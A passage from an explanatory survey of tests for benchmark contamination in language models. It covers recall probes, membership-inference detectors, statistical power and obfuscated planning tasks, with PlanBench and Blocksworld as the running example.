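*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from September, does give rates. Human experts split each task description into pieces, from broad to specific. The model first saw the task's ID and a few pieces, then received more each round while the experts looked for correct details that the prompts hadn't yet revealed. For every model tested, more than 65% of tasks showed what Chen and colleagues call clear leakage, and for more than 18% the model recalled parts of the fix or the tests. The 65% may include many guesses, because naming an affected file or function counts as a form of recall, and a model that knows Django well can often tell from half a bug report which file is at fault. Chen and colleagues report no matching rate for tasks newer than the models, so it's hard to say how much of the 65%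 would remain without such guesses.

Comparing a model's fix with the reference can also hide exposure. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, point out that a model may remember how a bug was fixed and write the fix differently, just as it may infer the reference fix from the bug report. Their probe tests for the surrounding code instead. It uses snippets that occur more than once in the project, contain a word found in few other projects, and give little clue to that word beforehand. The model sees the text up to the word and scores a hit if any of its many attempted continuations contains it. If an unexposed model would score a hit with probability *P*<sub>0</sub>, the chance of at least *k* hits in *n* probes is

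*p* = Σ<sub>*i*=*k*</sub><sup>*n*</sup> C(*n*, *i*) *P*<sub>0</sub><sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *P*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup>.

With *P*<sub>0</sub> at 0.1, one of the values Wu and colleagues suggest, six hits in 20 probes give *p* ≈ 0.011. The formula assumes the probes are independent, but snippets from one project are not fully independent. If the project passes, a second stage checks whether the fix was still in its public code at the model's cutoff. On three open models with known training data, the two stages together wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the clean tasks.

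### Error rates of completion tests

*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) measured how often completion probes go wrong. The study gave seven open models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of the words in each MATH-500 problem. It flagged a problem if the model's continuation and the real ending scored at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much wording two texts share in the same order. It also recorded exact matches. The control was 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models.

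How often problems were flagged depended heavily on how much text remained after the prefix. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems flagged for four of the models when they were given the first 60% of each problem. The last column counts only flags where models from other families typically did not come close to the real ending (a median ROUGE-L below 0.5).

| Model | At most 8 words left | At least 25 words left | All problems | Flagged for this model but not other families |
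|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.5 | 5.5 | 22.6 | 11.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 15.7 | 0 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 17.4 | 0 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 11.8 | 0 | 8.0 | 1.6 |

Short endings are easy to guess. Anand expected stock phrases to explain at least 30% of the flags, but comparing the endings with those of other problems removed only 21%. More often, a problem's own beginning determined its last few words, for instance by defining a quantity that the final question asks for.

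On the AIME problems, exact match gave no false alarms with 40% or 60% prefixes. With 80% prefixes, it flagged 8.6% of the model–problem pairs, and still 6.2% on the 2026 problems alone. Many AIME problems end in a short request such as "Find m+n", and an 80% prefix can leave only that request to complete. Anand therefore recommends prefixes of at most 60%, endings of at least 15 words, exact match rather than ROUGE-L thresholds, and controls written in the same style after the model's cutoff.

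The comparison with other model families filters out predictable endings and leaves a clear signal for Qwen2.5. But if every company trained on the same public file of a famous benchmark and every model reproduces it, their outputs match and the filter discards real recall. New control items don't have this problem.

The same study gives reason to distrust negative results from this test. Earlier work had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 exactly. Anand found a rate of 2.6% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is the same model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The fine-tuning may have removed the ability to recite the problems while preserving some of the score gain from having seen them, although Anand did not test whether the gain remained. Companies also train their closed models at length after pretraining, so a failure to recite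 a benchmark is weak evidence that the base model never saw it.

Most closed models also accept only chat messages, so an evaluator has to phrase the probe as a request, which the model can refuse or answer with a paraphrase. Anand instead fed the prefixes in as raw text for the model to continue. The error rates may therefore differ for closed models.

### Reciting the Blocksworld domain

A chatbot will usually pass a recall probe on the Blocksworld domain file. Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues observe in *ALPSBench* that chatbots now often reproduce whole domains such as Blocksworld without being explicitly asked. They see this as a problem for benchmarks that ask a model to write the domain file, because the model can answer by reciting it. PlanBench's prompts already contain the rules, and reciting them doesn't produce a plan.

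Textbooks, lecture notes and competition archives have printed the Blocksworld rules for decades. A model that recites them has seen the domain, as the exposure list already indicated, but it may not have seen any PlanBench instance. Recognising a domain also doesn't fully explain success in it. When Corrêa and colleagues scrambled the names in their tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro still named four of the domains. In four others, where it didn't name a familiar domain, it solved at most four fewer tasks per domain than it had with the normal names. The model may have recognised more than it wrote down, but the result doesn't suggest that it depended on being able to name the domain.

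Mystery Blocksworld is a better target. Its word pairings, such as "feast" for unstacking, meet Wu and colleagues' three criteria: they recur throughout the benchmark's files, they are rare elsewhere, and they can't be guessed from knowledge of blocks. An evaluator could give the model two pairings and ask for the other two. A correct answer would be good evidence that the training data contained PlanBench or one of the many papers that quote it, but it would not be evidence about particular instances.

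Apart from the fixed format, a Blocksworld instance contains little to remember. A five-block instance is one of about 250,000 combinations of start and goal, so memorising it exactly is like memorising a six-digit number. The instances also resemble one another closely, so a model trained on thousands of them would be unlikely to retain a particular one. It could still have learned a great deal about solving Blocksworld, even if it failed every recall probe.

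### A probe on a PDDL instance

The cut has to come at a point where the rest of the file doesn't follow from the beginning. This invented five-block instance is in the style of the public ones:

```
(:objects a b c d e)
(:init (on-table a) (on d a)
       (on-table e) (on b e) (on c b)
       (clear c) (clear d) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on a c) (on c e) (on e d)))
```

The evaluator should cut the text just before the goal, because the goal is a random arrangement that doesn't follow from the start. A cut after `(on c b)` would be a mistake, since blocks c and d have nothing on top of them and anyone who knows the rules can write the next line. Five blocks allow 500 goals that differ from the start, whereas three would allow only 12 and make lucky guesses common. The goal is still far shorter than the 15 words Anand recommends, so the controls are more important.

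PlanBench's public generator makes the controls easy to produce. The evaluator takes, say, 50 five-block instances from the public set and generates 50 more with the same settings and layout. The evaluator then discards any new instance that is identical to a public one or differs only in its block names.

Each model then receives every instance with its goal removed, under two prompts. The guided prompt names PlanBench and asks for the published goal, while the general prompt asks for any suitable goal. The guided prompt should also say that the new instances come from PlanBench, even though this is false, so that the wording is the same for both sets. Both sets should also get the same number of attempts per instance. An answer counts as a hit if it contains exactly the facts in the removed goal.

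Suppose the guided prompt gives these results for models from two companies:

| | Hits on 50 public instances | Hits on 50 new instances |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 |

If public and new goals were equally easy for model A, its ten hits would favour the public set at least this strongly about 0.8% of the time. Model B's results make it less likely that the public goals are easier to guess. A much lower hit rate for model A under the general prompt would strengthen the case. It would then be reasonable to conclude that model A's training data contained at least some of the public instances.

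If a model instead scored nine hits on both the public and the new tasks, that would suggest that the generator favours certain goals and that the model has learned to predict them. If both models scored nine hits on the public tasks and one on the new tasks, that would suggest that both had seen the files. In that case, a rule that discards answers the two models share would give the wrong result.

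Model B's single public hit does not mean that its training data were cleaner. Ravichander and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model recovered about seven times as many hard words from fiction as the 7-billion-parameter version. If model B is smaller than model A, it may have trained on the same files and retained less of them.

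## Testing for traces in the outputs, and what a clean result rules out

A model trained on a benchmark may be unable to recite it but still predict its text slightly better than similar text it wasn't trained on. *Membership inference* uses such differences, drawn from a model's outputs or probabilities, to judge whether a text was in its training data. The difference is usually too small to detect for a single planning task, so most tests combine the evidence from a whole benchmark.

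As with recall probes, a positive result can have causes other than training on the benchmark. A negative result may only mean that the test was too weak, but with these tests an evaluator can sometimes calculate how weak it was.

### From likelihood to Min-K%

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. The oldest test averages the log probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. Training on a text raises this average, so a high value may mean the model was trained on that text. But very predictable text, such as a list of Blocksworld facts, gets a high value even if the model has never seen it. One correction compares the value with how much the file compressor zlib can shrink the text, because repetitive text compresses well.

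The Min-K% test, from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), averages the log probabilities of only the *k*% of tokens that the model rated least likely. Unseen text usually contains a few tokens with very low probabilities, and training on a text tends to raise them.

In an invented example, a model scores two texts of ten tokens each. It gives eight tokens of the first text a probability of 0.95 and the other two 0.02, and it gives every token of the second text 0.44. The average log-probability is −0.82 for both. With *k* = 20, Min-K% averages only the two least likely tokens of each text, which gives −3.9 for the first and −0.8 for the second. By this test, the second text is much more likely to have been in the training data.

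Min-K% should suit planning files better than the plain average does. Most tokens in a Blocksworld instance follow from the format, and the ones that are hard to predict are mainly the block names, which the generator placed at random. If the model has memorised a particular instance, it should assign higher probabilities to those names. However, according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% tends to flag unseen text that consists of common words. A refinement, Min-K%++, corrects for this by normalising each token's probability, but it needs the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position.

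Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) measured the older detectors on 11 open models whose training data are known. Even when the task was to separate whole datasets instead of single texts, the plain average reached only 0.585 and Min-K% 0.599. The version corrected for compression reached 0.759.

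### Comparing old text with new text

To test a detector, researchers need some text that the model saw in training and some that it didn't. The easy way to get both is to split text by date. *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes another detector of this family, describes how a standard test set called WikiMIA does this with Wikipedia pages about events, using their timestamps to decide which pages count as seen. But pages about recent events also mention different years, people and subjects, so a detector can separate the two groups by these differences without detecting anything about training.

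A simple check is to train a classifier to tell seen texts from unseen ones using only the text, without access to the model under test. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) ran this check on six of their own set-ups, in which the seen and unseen texts came from different collections. The classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.95, so a detector with the same score on those texts would have given no evidence about the model's training. The team then split single collections at random and trained models on one half of each. On these splits, the text-only classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.54, about the same as guessing.

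Comparing PlanBench with a planning benchmark published after the model's cutoff has the same problem, because the two differ in domains, wording and task size. New instances from PlanBench's own generator, which are also the controls in the recall probe, avoid this problem. Few other kinds of benchmark offer a control this good. The text-only classifier is still worth running, because a later version of the generator might name or order things differently.

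### Testing for the published order

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that doesn't need unseen text. Suppose a public file lists 1,000 test items in random order. If a model never trained on the file, the published order is no more likely than any other to receive a high probability. But training on the file may teach the model which item follows which, and it will then give the published order a higher probability than most shuffled versions.

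The test relies on the items being *exchangeable*, which means that every order was equally likely when the file was made. In its basic form, the evaluator computes the log-probability of the whole file in the published order and in *m* random orders. The *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled orders with a higher log-probability) / (*m* + 1).

With 100 shuffles, *p* can't fall below about 0.01, however strong the preference. Oren and colleagues therefore prefer a second form, which cuts the file into consecutive pieces and shuffles within each piece. For piece *i*, the evaluator calculates

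*s*<sub>*i*</sub> = log-probability of the published order − average log-probability of the shuffled orders,

and then tests whether the average of all the *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is above zero. This uses the size of each preference as well as its direction, so the *p*-value can become extremely small.

To see how many copies the test needs, the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, most of them of about 1,000 items. They included each set between 1 and 100 times. The test missed all three sets that appeared once, with *p*-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For every set that appeared ten times or more, the *p*-value was below one in ten billion. In a further experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at around four.

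The test found little on public models. It gave *p* = 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, which is borderline given the number of tests run, and two models showed mild signs of exposure to MMLU. Oren and colleagues had to leave out 14 of MMLU's 57 parts because the test flagged them even for models that could not have seen them, probably because the questions in those parts were not in random order.

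A test that compares a planning file's original order with shuffled versions could give a false positive. If a Blocksworld file lists all the three-block tasks before the four-block ones, a model might assign that order a higher probability simply because it groups tasks of similar size. The evaluator can prevent this by shuffling only among tasks of the same size. A false negative is harder to prevent. PDDL instances normally come as separate files, and a developer's crawl may have stored each as its own document. The model could then have trained on every instance many times without the instances ever appearing in a fixed order. The test detects only verbatim exposure, so it also misses reworded or obfuscated copies.

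### Why closed models rule out most of these tests

The order test requires what Casper and colleagues call grey-box access, although the title of its paper includes the words "black box". The evaluator must be able to supply a text and get back the probability of each token in it. The plain average and Min-K% require the same access, and Min-K%++ requires more. Some companies return probabilities for the words the model writes, but these tests need probabilities for the benchmark's text.

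According to Lau and colleagues, the major providers increasingly restrict or turn off access to output probabilities. They cite two 2024 papers that suggest why. One showed that these probabilities leak proprietary information about the model, and the other recovered part of a production model through a company's public interface. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to withhold the probabilities, unrelated to hiding contamination.

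### Counting how often context changes a prediction

Lau and colleagues designed a test for models that return only text. It builds on an earlier grey-box method, CoDeC, and on the observation that reading a few similar texts first helps a model predict a text it has never seen, because they supply vocabulary and format. But when the model has memorised the text, it often predicts the next token correctly from memory, and the similar texts can pull it towards their own wording.

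The test works as follows:

1. The evaluator takes up to 100 texts from the dataset. For each one, the three most similar other texts in the dataset serve as context, cut to 100 tokens each.
2. In each text, the evaluator selects up to 16 positions where the preceding tokens also occur in the context.
3. At each position *j*, the model predicts the next token twice, once with the context and once without it. Both times it also receives the true text up to that position.
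4. The evaluator records *δ*<sub>*j*</sub> = (1 if the prediction with context is correct, otherwise 0) − (1 if the prediction without context is correct, otherwise 0).

A value of +1 means that the context corrected a wrong prediction, −1 that it spoiled a correct one, and 0 that it made no difference to correctness. The contamination score uses only the positions where *δ*<sub>*j*</sub> is not zero. If *μ* is the average of *δ*<sub>*j*</sub> over those positions, the score is

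*S* = (1 − *μ*) / 2,

which is simply the share of changes in which the context did harm. In one patent text from the training data of Pythia-410M, a small open model, context helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, so *S* = 11/13 ≈ 0.85. In a patent text from 2025, it helped at 10 and hurt at 1, so *S* = 1/11 ≈ 0.09. These two examples use changes from throughout the text, while the budgeted test checks only the selected positions.

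Testing only selected positions reduces the number of model calls, since context changes the outcome at only about a tenth of all positions. With two predictions at each of 16 positions in each of 100 texts, testing one dataset takes at most 2 × 16 × 100 = 3,200 calls.

On the 11 open models, the test separated seen from unseen datasets with a mean AUROC of 0.952, close to CoDeC's 0.961 and far above the scores of the three older detectors. When Lau and colleagues set the threshold for each model using only the other models' unseen data, the test caught 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. It is much weaker on single texts, with an AUROC of 0.780.

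All the unseen datasets in this comparison were newer than the models' training data, so the problem with dates applies here too. A text-only classifier reached 0.718. To rule out dates as the explanation, the team randomly assigned 16 newer collections to be seen or unseen, then fine-tuned open models on the seen ones, producing 56 models. The mean AUROC was then 0.858. Because the assignment was random, the test must have been detecting exposure. But these models had trained on the material recently and in concentrated form, which makes some traces easier to find than after ordinary pretraining. Min-K%, for example, rose from 0.599 to 0.879.

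Lau and colleagues describe the score as a measure of how similar a dataset is to the training corpus, and they don't consider it suited to telling apart two random halves of one dataset. Published PlanBench instances and new ones from the same generator are in effect two such halves. A high score on PlanBench could therefore mean that the model trained on a lot of Blocksworld material, whether or not that material included PlanBench.

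### The trial on commercial models

Lau and colleagues also tried the test on five commercial models: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The tests cost at most $133 in total. Because the team had no known training data to check against, they used material from 2026 as a control for each model and tested whether older, widely copied text scored higher.

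Chat models normally answer a text instead of continuing it, so the test depends on *prefill*, a feature that lets the user write the beginning of the model's reply. On open models, prefill worked almost as well as plain text, and the prediction was correct at about 73% of positions.

The two Claude models mostly did not continue the text, even with prefill. Without context, about 93% of their replies were in an assistant's voice, and the correct token appeared at only about 1% of positions. Their scores therefore depended mainly on whether the context kept the model from switching to that voice. Opus 4.5 got the maximum score of 1.00 on MATH-500, but this came from three changes in a single problem. Lau and colleagues call the Claude results unreliable and don't interpret them.

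The other three models did continue the text, but their scores did not separate clearly. The table shows four of the datasets.

| Model | Wikipedia | MMLU | Reddit posts from 2026 | AIME problems from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

All three models almost certainly trained on Wikipedia, yet DeepSeek-V3's score for it is lower than its score for material published after the model's release. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have higher scores for Wikipedia than for either control, but for Reddit the margins of error overlap. Neither of these two models has a published training cutoff, so they might have trained on some of the control material.

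Lau and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to the models' ability. A strong model predicts ordinary text correctly most of the time, so it makes few wrong predictions that context could correct, and the score depends on only a few positions. If they are right, the test will become less sensitive as models improve. It may also become impossible to run, since some providers have withdrawn prefill for their newer models.

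A low score from this trial would therefore have been no reason to trust a benchmark result. The test didn't clearly detect even Wikipedia.

### How much exposure a test can miss

A test's *power* is its chance of detecting exposure of a given extent when that exposure is present. Shihab and colleagues derive a rule for the power of any test that scores each benchmark item and averages the scores.

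Suppose that, for the model in question, items it never trained on have scores with mean *μ*<sub>0</sub> and standard deviation *σ*, and items it did train on have the higher mean *μ*<sub>1</sub>. The detector's *efficacy* is the difference between the two means, measured in standard deviations:

*e* = (*μ*<sub>1</sub> − *μ*<sub>0</sub>) / *σ*.

If the model trained on a share *α* of the benchmark's *m* items, the expected average score is higher than *μ*<sub>0</sub> by *α*(*μ*<sub>1</sub> − *μ*<sub>0</sub>). The average of *m* independent scores has a standard error of *σ*/√*m*. Dividing the increase by this standard error, we find that exposure raises the expected average by *α**e*√*m* standard errors.

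To limit false alarms to 5%, the evaluator flags a benchmark only if its average is at least 1.645 standard errors above *μ*<sub>0</sub>. For the average to cross that line 80% of the time, its expected value has to be another 0.841 standard errors higher. So *α**e*√*m* must be at least 1.645 + 0.841 = 2.486, and the smallest share of exposed items that the test can reliably detect is

*α*<sub>min</sub> ≈ 2.486 / (*e*√*m*).

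With *e* = 0.3 and the 600 Blocksworld instances in PlanBench, this gives a smallest detectable share of 2.486 / (0.3 × 24.5) ≈ 0.34. If the model had trained on 200 of the 600 instances, the test would miss it about one time in five. If the evaluator tests only 100 instances to save money, the smallest detectable share rises to 83%. Because of the square root, halving that share takes four times as many instances, and a published benchmark has a fixed number. If *e* is below about 0.1, the test would often miss a model that had trained on all 600.

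How well detection works depends heavily on the form in which the items appeared in the model's training data. In one experiment, Shihab and colleagues further trained a small open model on data that included four copies each of 200 reading-comprehension questions. They then measured how well grey-box detectors worked on the original questions. The last two columns show the rule applied to the results.

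| What the model trained on | Efficacy *e* | Detectable share of 600 items | Detectable share of 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact questions and answers | 0.741 | 14% | 34% |
| The same words in shuffled order | 0.343 | 30% | 72% |
| Answers only | 0.150 | 68% | None, even at 100% |

A larger repeat of the experiment included a matched model that had not trained on the questions at all. The effect for paraphrases fell between those for exact copies and shuffled words. The small effect for answers also appeared in the matched model, so it was not due to exposure. A model could therefore have trained only on the plans for a set of tasks without leaving a trace that these detectors would find.

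The rule assumes that the evaluator knows *μ*<sub>0</sub> exactly. In practice the evaluator estimates it from *n* control items, so *m* in the formula becomes 1/(1/*m* + 1/*n*). With 600 controls for 600 published tasks, the detectable share at *e* = 0.3 rises from 34% to 48%. With 6,000 controls it is 35%. A planning benchmark's generator can easily produce that many.

Items also have to be independent, and near-copies count as one. If block names are ignored, three blocks allow only 26 different pairs of a start and a fully specified goal. A set with many three-block tasks therefore has fewer independent items than its total count suggests.

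### Simulating the test instead of trusting the formula

Shihab and colleagues warn that the formula fails when *m* is small. They used it to plan tests for nine set-ups in which they knew what the models had trained on. The planned tests had between 14 and 72 items, which should have given 80% power, but the actual power was between 1% and 74%. Typically, the formula gave about 60% of the number of items the test needed. The likely reasons are that the average of a few dozen scores doesn't follow the bell curve that the formula assumes, and that the exact test the team used was stricter than a 5% false-alarm rate requires. They did not separate these two causes.

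Their remedy is to simulate the test before running it. The evaluator scores some items that the model is known to have trained on and some that it is known not to have trained on. A program then assembles these items into many artificial benchmarks with a chosen share of exposed items, runs the actual test on each benchmark, and counts how often it detects the exposure. Tests planned this way had between 79% and 92% power in eight of the nine set-ups. In the ninth, the simulated power never reached 80%, so the method did not recommend a number of items. The formula had recommended 22 items for that set-up, which gave only 1% power.

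The formula is probably fairly accurate at 600 items. In another experiment, the formula predicted that 208 to 371 items would be needed, and the test reached the target at 256 or 512, in each case the next larger size the team tried. The 83% figure for 100 items is rougher.

For a closed model, the main obstacle to both methods is that *e* is unknown. Measuring it requires items that the model certainly trained on and comparable ones that it certainly didn't, and Shihab and colleagues note that an outsider generally has neither. New planning instances can supply the items it didn't train on, but not the ones it did. The Blocksworld domain file is certainly in the training data, but it appears there so many times that testing on it would make any detector look far more sensitive than it is for a single instance.

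Borrowing a value of *e* from an open model is also risky. Wang, Li and colleagues found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) that later reinforcement learning can weaken the traces that detectors rely on. An evaluator can at most report the detectable share for several values of *e* and leave open which one applies.

### How often audits reached the right answer

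Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, checked how such tests perform outside the conditions their inventors chose. They applied three grey-box methods to 25 open models, mostly using datasets that they knew were or were not in the training data. Of 335 outcomes, 201 (60%) were correct.

LLM Dataset Inference combines several likelihood-based scores to test whether the suspect set looks more familiar to the model than a comparison set it was not trained on. When both sets came from the same source, the method got 28 of 32 outcomes right. It did worse on Olmo 2 with the official training and test parts of three benchmarks, where it got 12 of 18 right and always answering "not trained on" would have got 15. It correctly detected training on the training part of GSM8K, but it also flagged the training parts of MMLU and DROP, a reading benchmark,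 which the model had not trained on. The two parts of a benchmark can differ in difficulty or style, and the method probably picked up that difference.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference has a language model write a comparison set when none exists. When that model had about 2,000 texts to learn from, its output was easy to tell from the real text, and the difference hid any trace of training. Only 12 of 32 outcomes were correct, compared with 23 when it had nearly the full collections to learn from. PlanBench's 600 short Blocksworld tasks are far fewer than even the 2,000 texts.

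CoDeC measures how often an example from the same dataset lowers the model's confidence in a text. It roughly distinguished the kinds of material a model had trained on from the kinds it hadn't, but gave nearly the same scores to the seen and unseen parts of one dataset. The text-only test of Lau and colleagues builds on the same principle and probably shares this limit.

The overall rate of 60% depends on which methods, models and datasets the team included, so it isn't the chance that any one audit is right. For a planning benchmark, the results for LLM Dataset Inference are the most encouraging, because a generator supplies the kind of comparison set the method needs. But Zarzecki and colleagues ran their final test on at least 1,000 texts where they could, which is more than PlanBench has for Blocksworld. The method also needs probabilities that most closed models don't return. The team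 concludes that statistical tests can't yet replace openness about training data.

### What a clean result on PlanBench would mean

Suppose a company gives an evaluator access to token probabilities for one of its models. The evaluator compares the 600 published Blocksworld instances with 6,000 new ones, using a detector whose efficacy is assumed to be 0.3, and finds no difference. If the model had trained on all 600 instances, the test would almost certainly have detected it. The chance of detection would have been 80% if the model had trained on 210 of them, and only about one in three if it had trained on 100. The clean result is good evidence against training on the whole file, but weak evidence against training on a small part of it.

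If the true efficacy is 0.1, even the first of these conclusions fails, because the test would then have missed training on all 600 instances about a quarter of the time. A report that states only "no contamination found" doesn't show this, or whether the test worked at all. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes seven faults in its own audit software and warns that readers can't tell from published numbers whether an audit found no problem or checked the wrong place. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) reports its results better, calling them inconclusive when the margins of error included zero.

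The exposure list leaves open the possibility that the company ran the public generator during reinforcement learning. Comparing published and new instances can't detect this at any sample size, because both sets would be equally similar to the training tasks. The model would pass the test however much practice had raised its score. To look for this kind of exposure, an evaluator has to change the tasks themselves and compare the scores.

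## Comparing scores on the original task and on a changed copy

If practice on Blocksworld raised a model's score, the score should fall when the tasks change in a way that makes the practice less useful. An evaluator can test this by giving the model the original tasks and a changed copy. The comparison needs only the model's answers, so it works on any closed model. Unlike recall probes and membership inference, it also tests whether practice affected the score. But a change that removes the benefit of practice usually makes the task harder or easier in other ways too.

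### Four ways to change a task

| Change | What no longer helps the model | What may still help | What else can move the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instances from the same generator | Memorised plans for the published instances | Practice in the domain | Differences in task size |
| Obfuscation | Associations with the usual names | Practice in the domain, if the model recognises the structure | The work of keeping track of strange names |
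| Added constraints | Plans and routines that break the constraint | Familiar names and rules | The constraint can make the task harder or easier |
| Newly written domains | Practice in the old domain | Practice in similar domains and in reading PDDL | Old and new domains can differ in difficulty |

Comparing scores on published tasks and on new ones from the same generator can reveal only memorised answers, because practice on other tasks from that generator helps equally with both. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model on tasks and plans from ten competition domains. On 1,000 new tasks from those domains, 82.9% of its plans were valid, but on 500 tasks from two other domains, none were. A larger model with broader training would probably transfer more of what it learned to other domains, but a good score on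 new instances doesn't rule out heavy practice in the domain.

The new instances also have to match the old ones in size. Valmeekam and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the published Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, but 23.6% of 110 tasks with 6 to 20 blocks. Their aim was to test larger tasks. The drop would be badly misleading as evidence of contamination, because the larger tasks needed plans of 20 to 40 steps and the published ones needed at most 16.

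Obfuscation tests how much the model relies on the usual names. Because the task's structure stays the same, any difference in the score comes from how the model handles the wording, chance, or both.

Adding a constraint changes the task itself. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) presents CoPE, a benchmark that adds one-sentence constraints to Blocksworld and to CoinCollector, a domain about finding a coin in a house. CoPE has 100 constraints for each domain, each paired with one task for testing. In one example, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is next to them, and the goal is to swap red and blue. Without a constraint, this takes four steps. If the model also has to move the yellow block immediately after the red one, it takes six. If no stack may be more than one block high, the goal is impossible.

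The constraints often halved the share of correct plans, and Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in the test, lost around 30%. Constraints like the one on the yellow block make a memorised plan useless, but they also require more planning, so a model with no exposure to Blocksworld would presumably have scored lower too. Other constraints in CoPE replace the starting state or the goal. For instance, putting all three blocks on the table at the start shortens the example to two steps and leaves an ordinary Blocksworld task, in which practice helps as much as before.

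Newly written domains remove the most exposure. Tantakoun and colleagues wrote 24 for ALPSBench, with subjects from a laundromat to a vertical farm. They required each to have its own planning dynamics, so renaming an existing domain didn't count as novelty. They also required clear names, so that obfuscation wouldn't add to the difficulty of a new domain. To keep the domains new, they propose to publish only the English descriptions, hold back the PDDL files, score submissions on their own server and add more domains over time.

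ALPSBench asks models to write the domain file from an English description, or to find errors in one, rather than to produce plans. The nine models mostly wrote files that a planner could read, but the files often described the wrong rules. GPT-5-mini had the best result, with 5 of 16 domains passing a check of whether plans from the original and from the model's version worked in both. These results are not evidence about exposure to Blocksworld, because ALPSBench has no matched set of familiar domains for comparison. The domains could still be a good source of planning tasks, though the eight in the easy tier would reduce exposure less than the others, since Tantakoun and colleagues describe their dynamics as typical of well-known planning benchmarks.

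In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) asked four closed models from OpenAI and Google for plans in both old and new domains. The old domains were Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper (a robot carrying balls), and the two new ones, written for the study, were about balancing server loads and placing hospital patients. The models did not do systematically worse in the new domains. Familiarity with the old domains could still have helped, offsetting the greater length of their tasks. The solvable Logistics tasks needed between 9 and 63 steps, while the server tasks needed between 3 and 8. This mismatch is hard to correct for because, as they point out, length is a poor guide to difficulty. Each domain also had only eight solvable tasks.

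### PlanBench scores in 2024

PlanBench results followed a simple pattern for the benchmark's first two years. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 405B, the best of ten ordinary language models, solved 62.6% of the 600 Blocksworld tasks. No model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld, which describes the same tasks in misleading words.

Then o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, solved 97.8% of the original tasks and 52.8% of the Mystery tasks. It solved 37.3% on the team's newer version, which uses random strings as names.

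The team changed both the names and the prompt format before the further fall of 15.5 points. The prompt went from English to a full PDDL description, and the team had found earlier that ordinary language models did better with English. The new format, the new names and the loss of any benefit from training on the published Mystery tasks could each have contributed to o1-preview's lower score. To isolate the effect of the names, the team would also have had to test the published names in the new format.

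### 360 new tasks in eight domains

Corrêa and colleagues took eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, using the size ranges of the competition's test set. They also made an obfuscated copy of all 360 tasks, replacing every action, relation and object name with a random string. Each model got one attempt per task, without tools. The prompt contained the domain and task in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They checked the plans with VAL.

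Three conventional planners ran on the same tasks, with limits of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. LAMA, the usual baseline in such studies, solved 204 tasks. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had each won a track of the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234. These figures are the same for the original tasks and the changed copy.

| Model | Solved, original names | Solved, scrambled names | Drop in percentage points | *z* |
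|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 14.7 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 17.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 3.9 | 1.1 |

The last column measures statistical strength, as explained below. With the original names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more of the 360 tasks than the best conventional planner. That lead is within the margin of error, and the planners needed far less computation. Still, two years earlier language models were failing on tasks with five blocks, whereas the new tasks have up to 477 blocks and some need plans of more than 1,000 steps.

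A drop in points can understate the loss when a model's original score is low. GPT-4.1 lost 5.6 points, much less than GPT-5, but its score fell to zero. As a share of the tasks solved with the original names, the drop was 26% for GPT-5, 41% for DeepSeek-R1 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The effect was uneven across domains. Each cell shows how many of the 45 tasks were solved with the original names and then with scrambled names.

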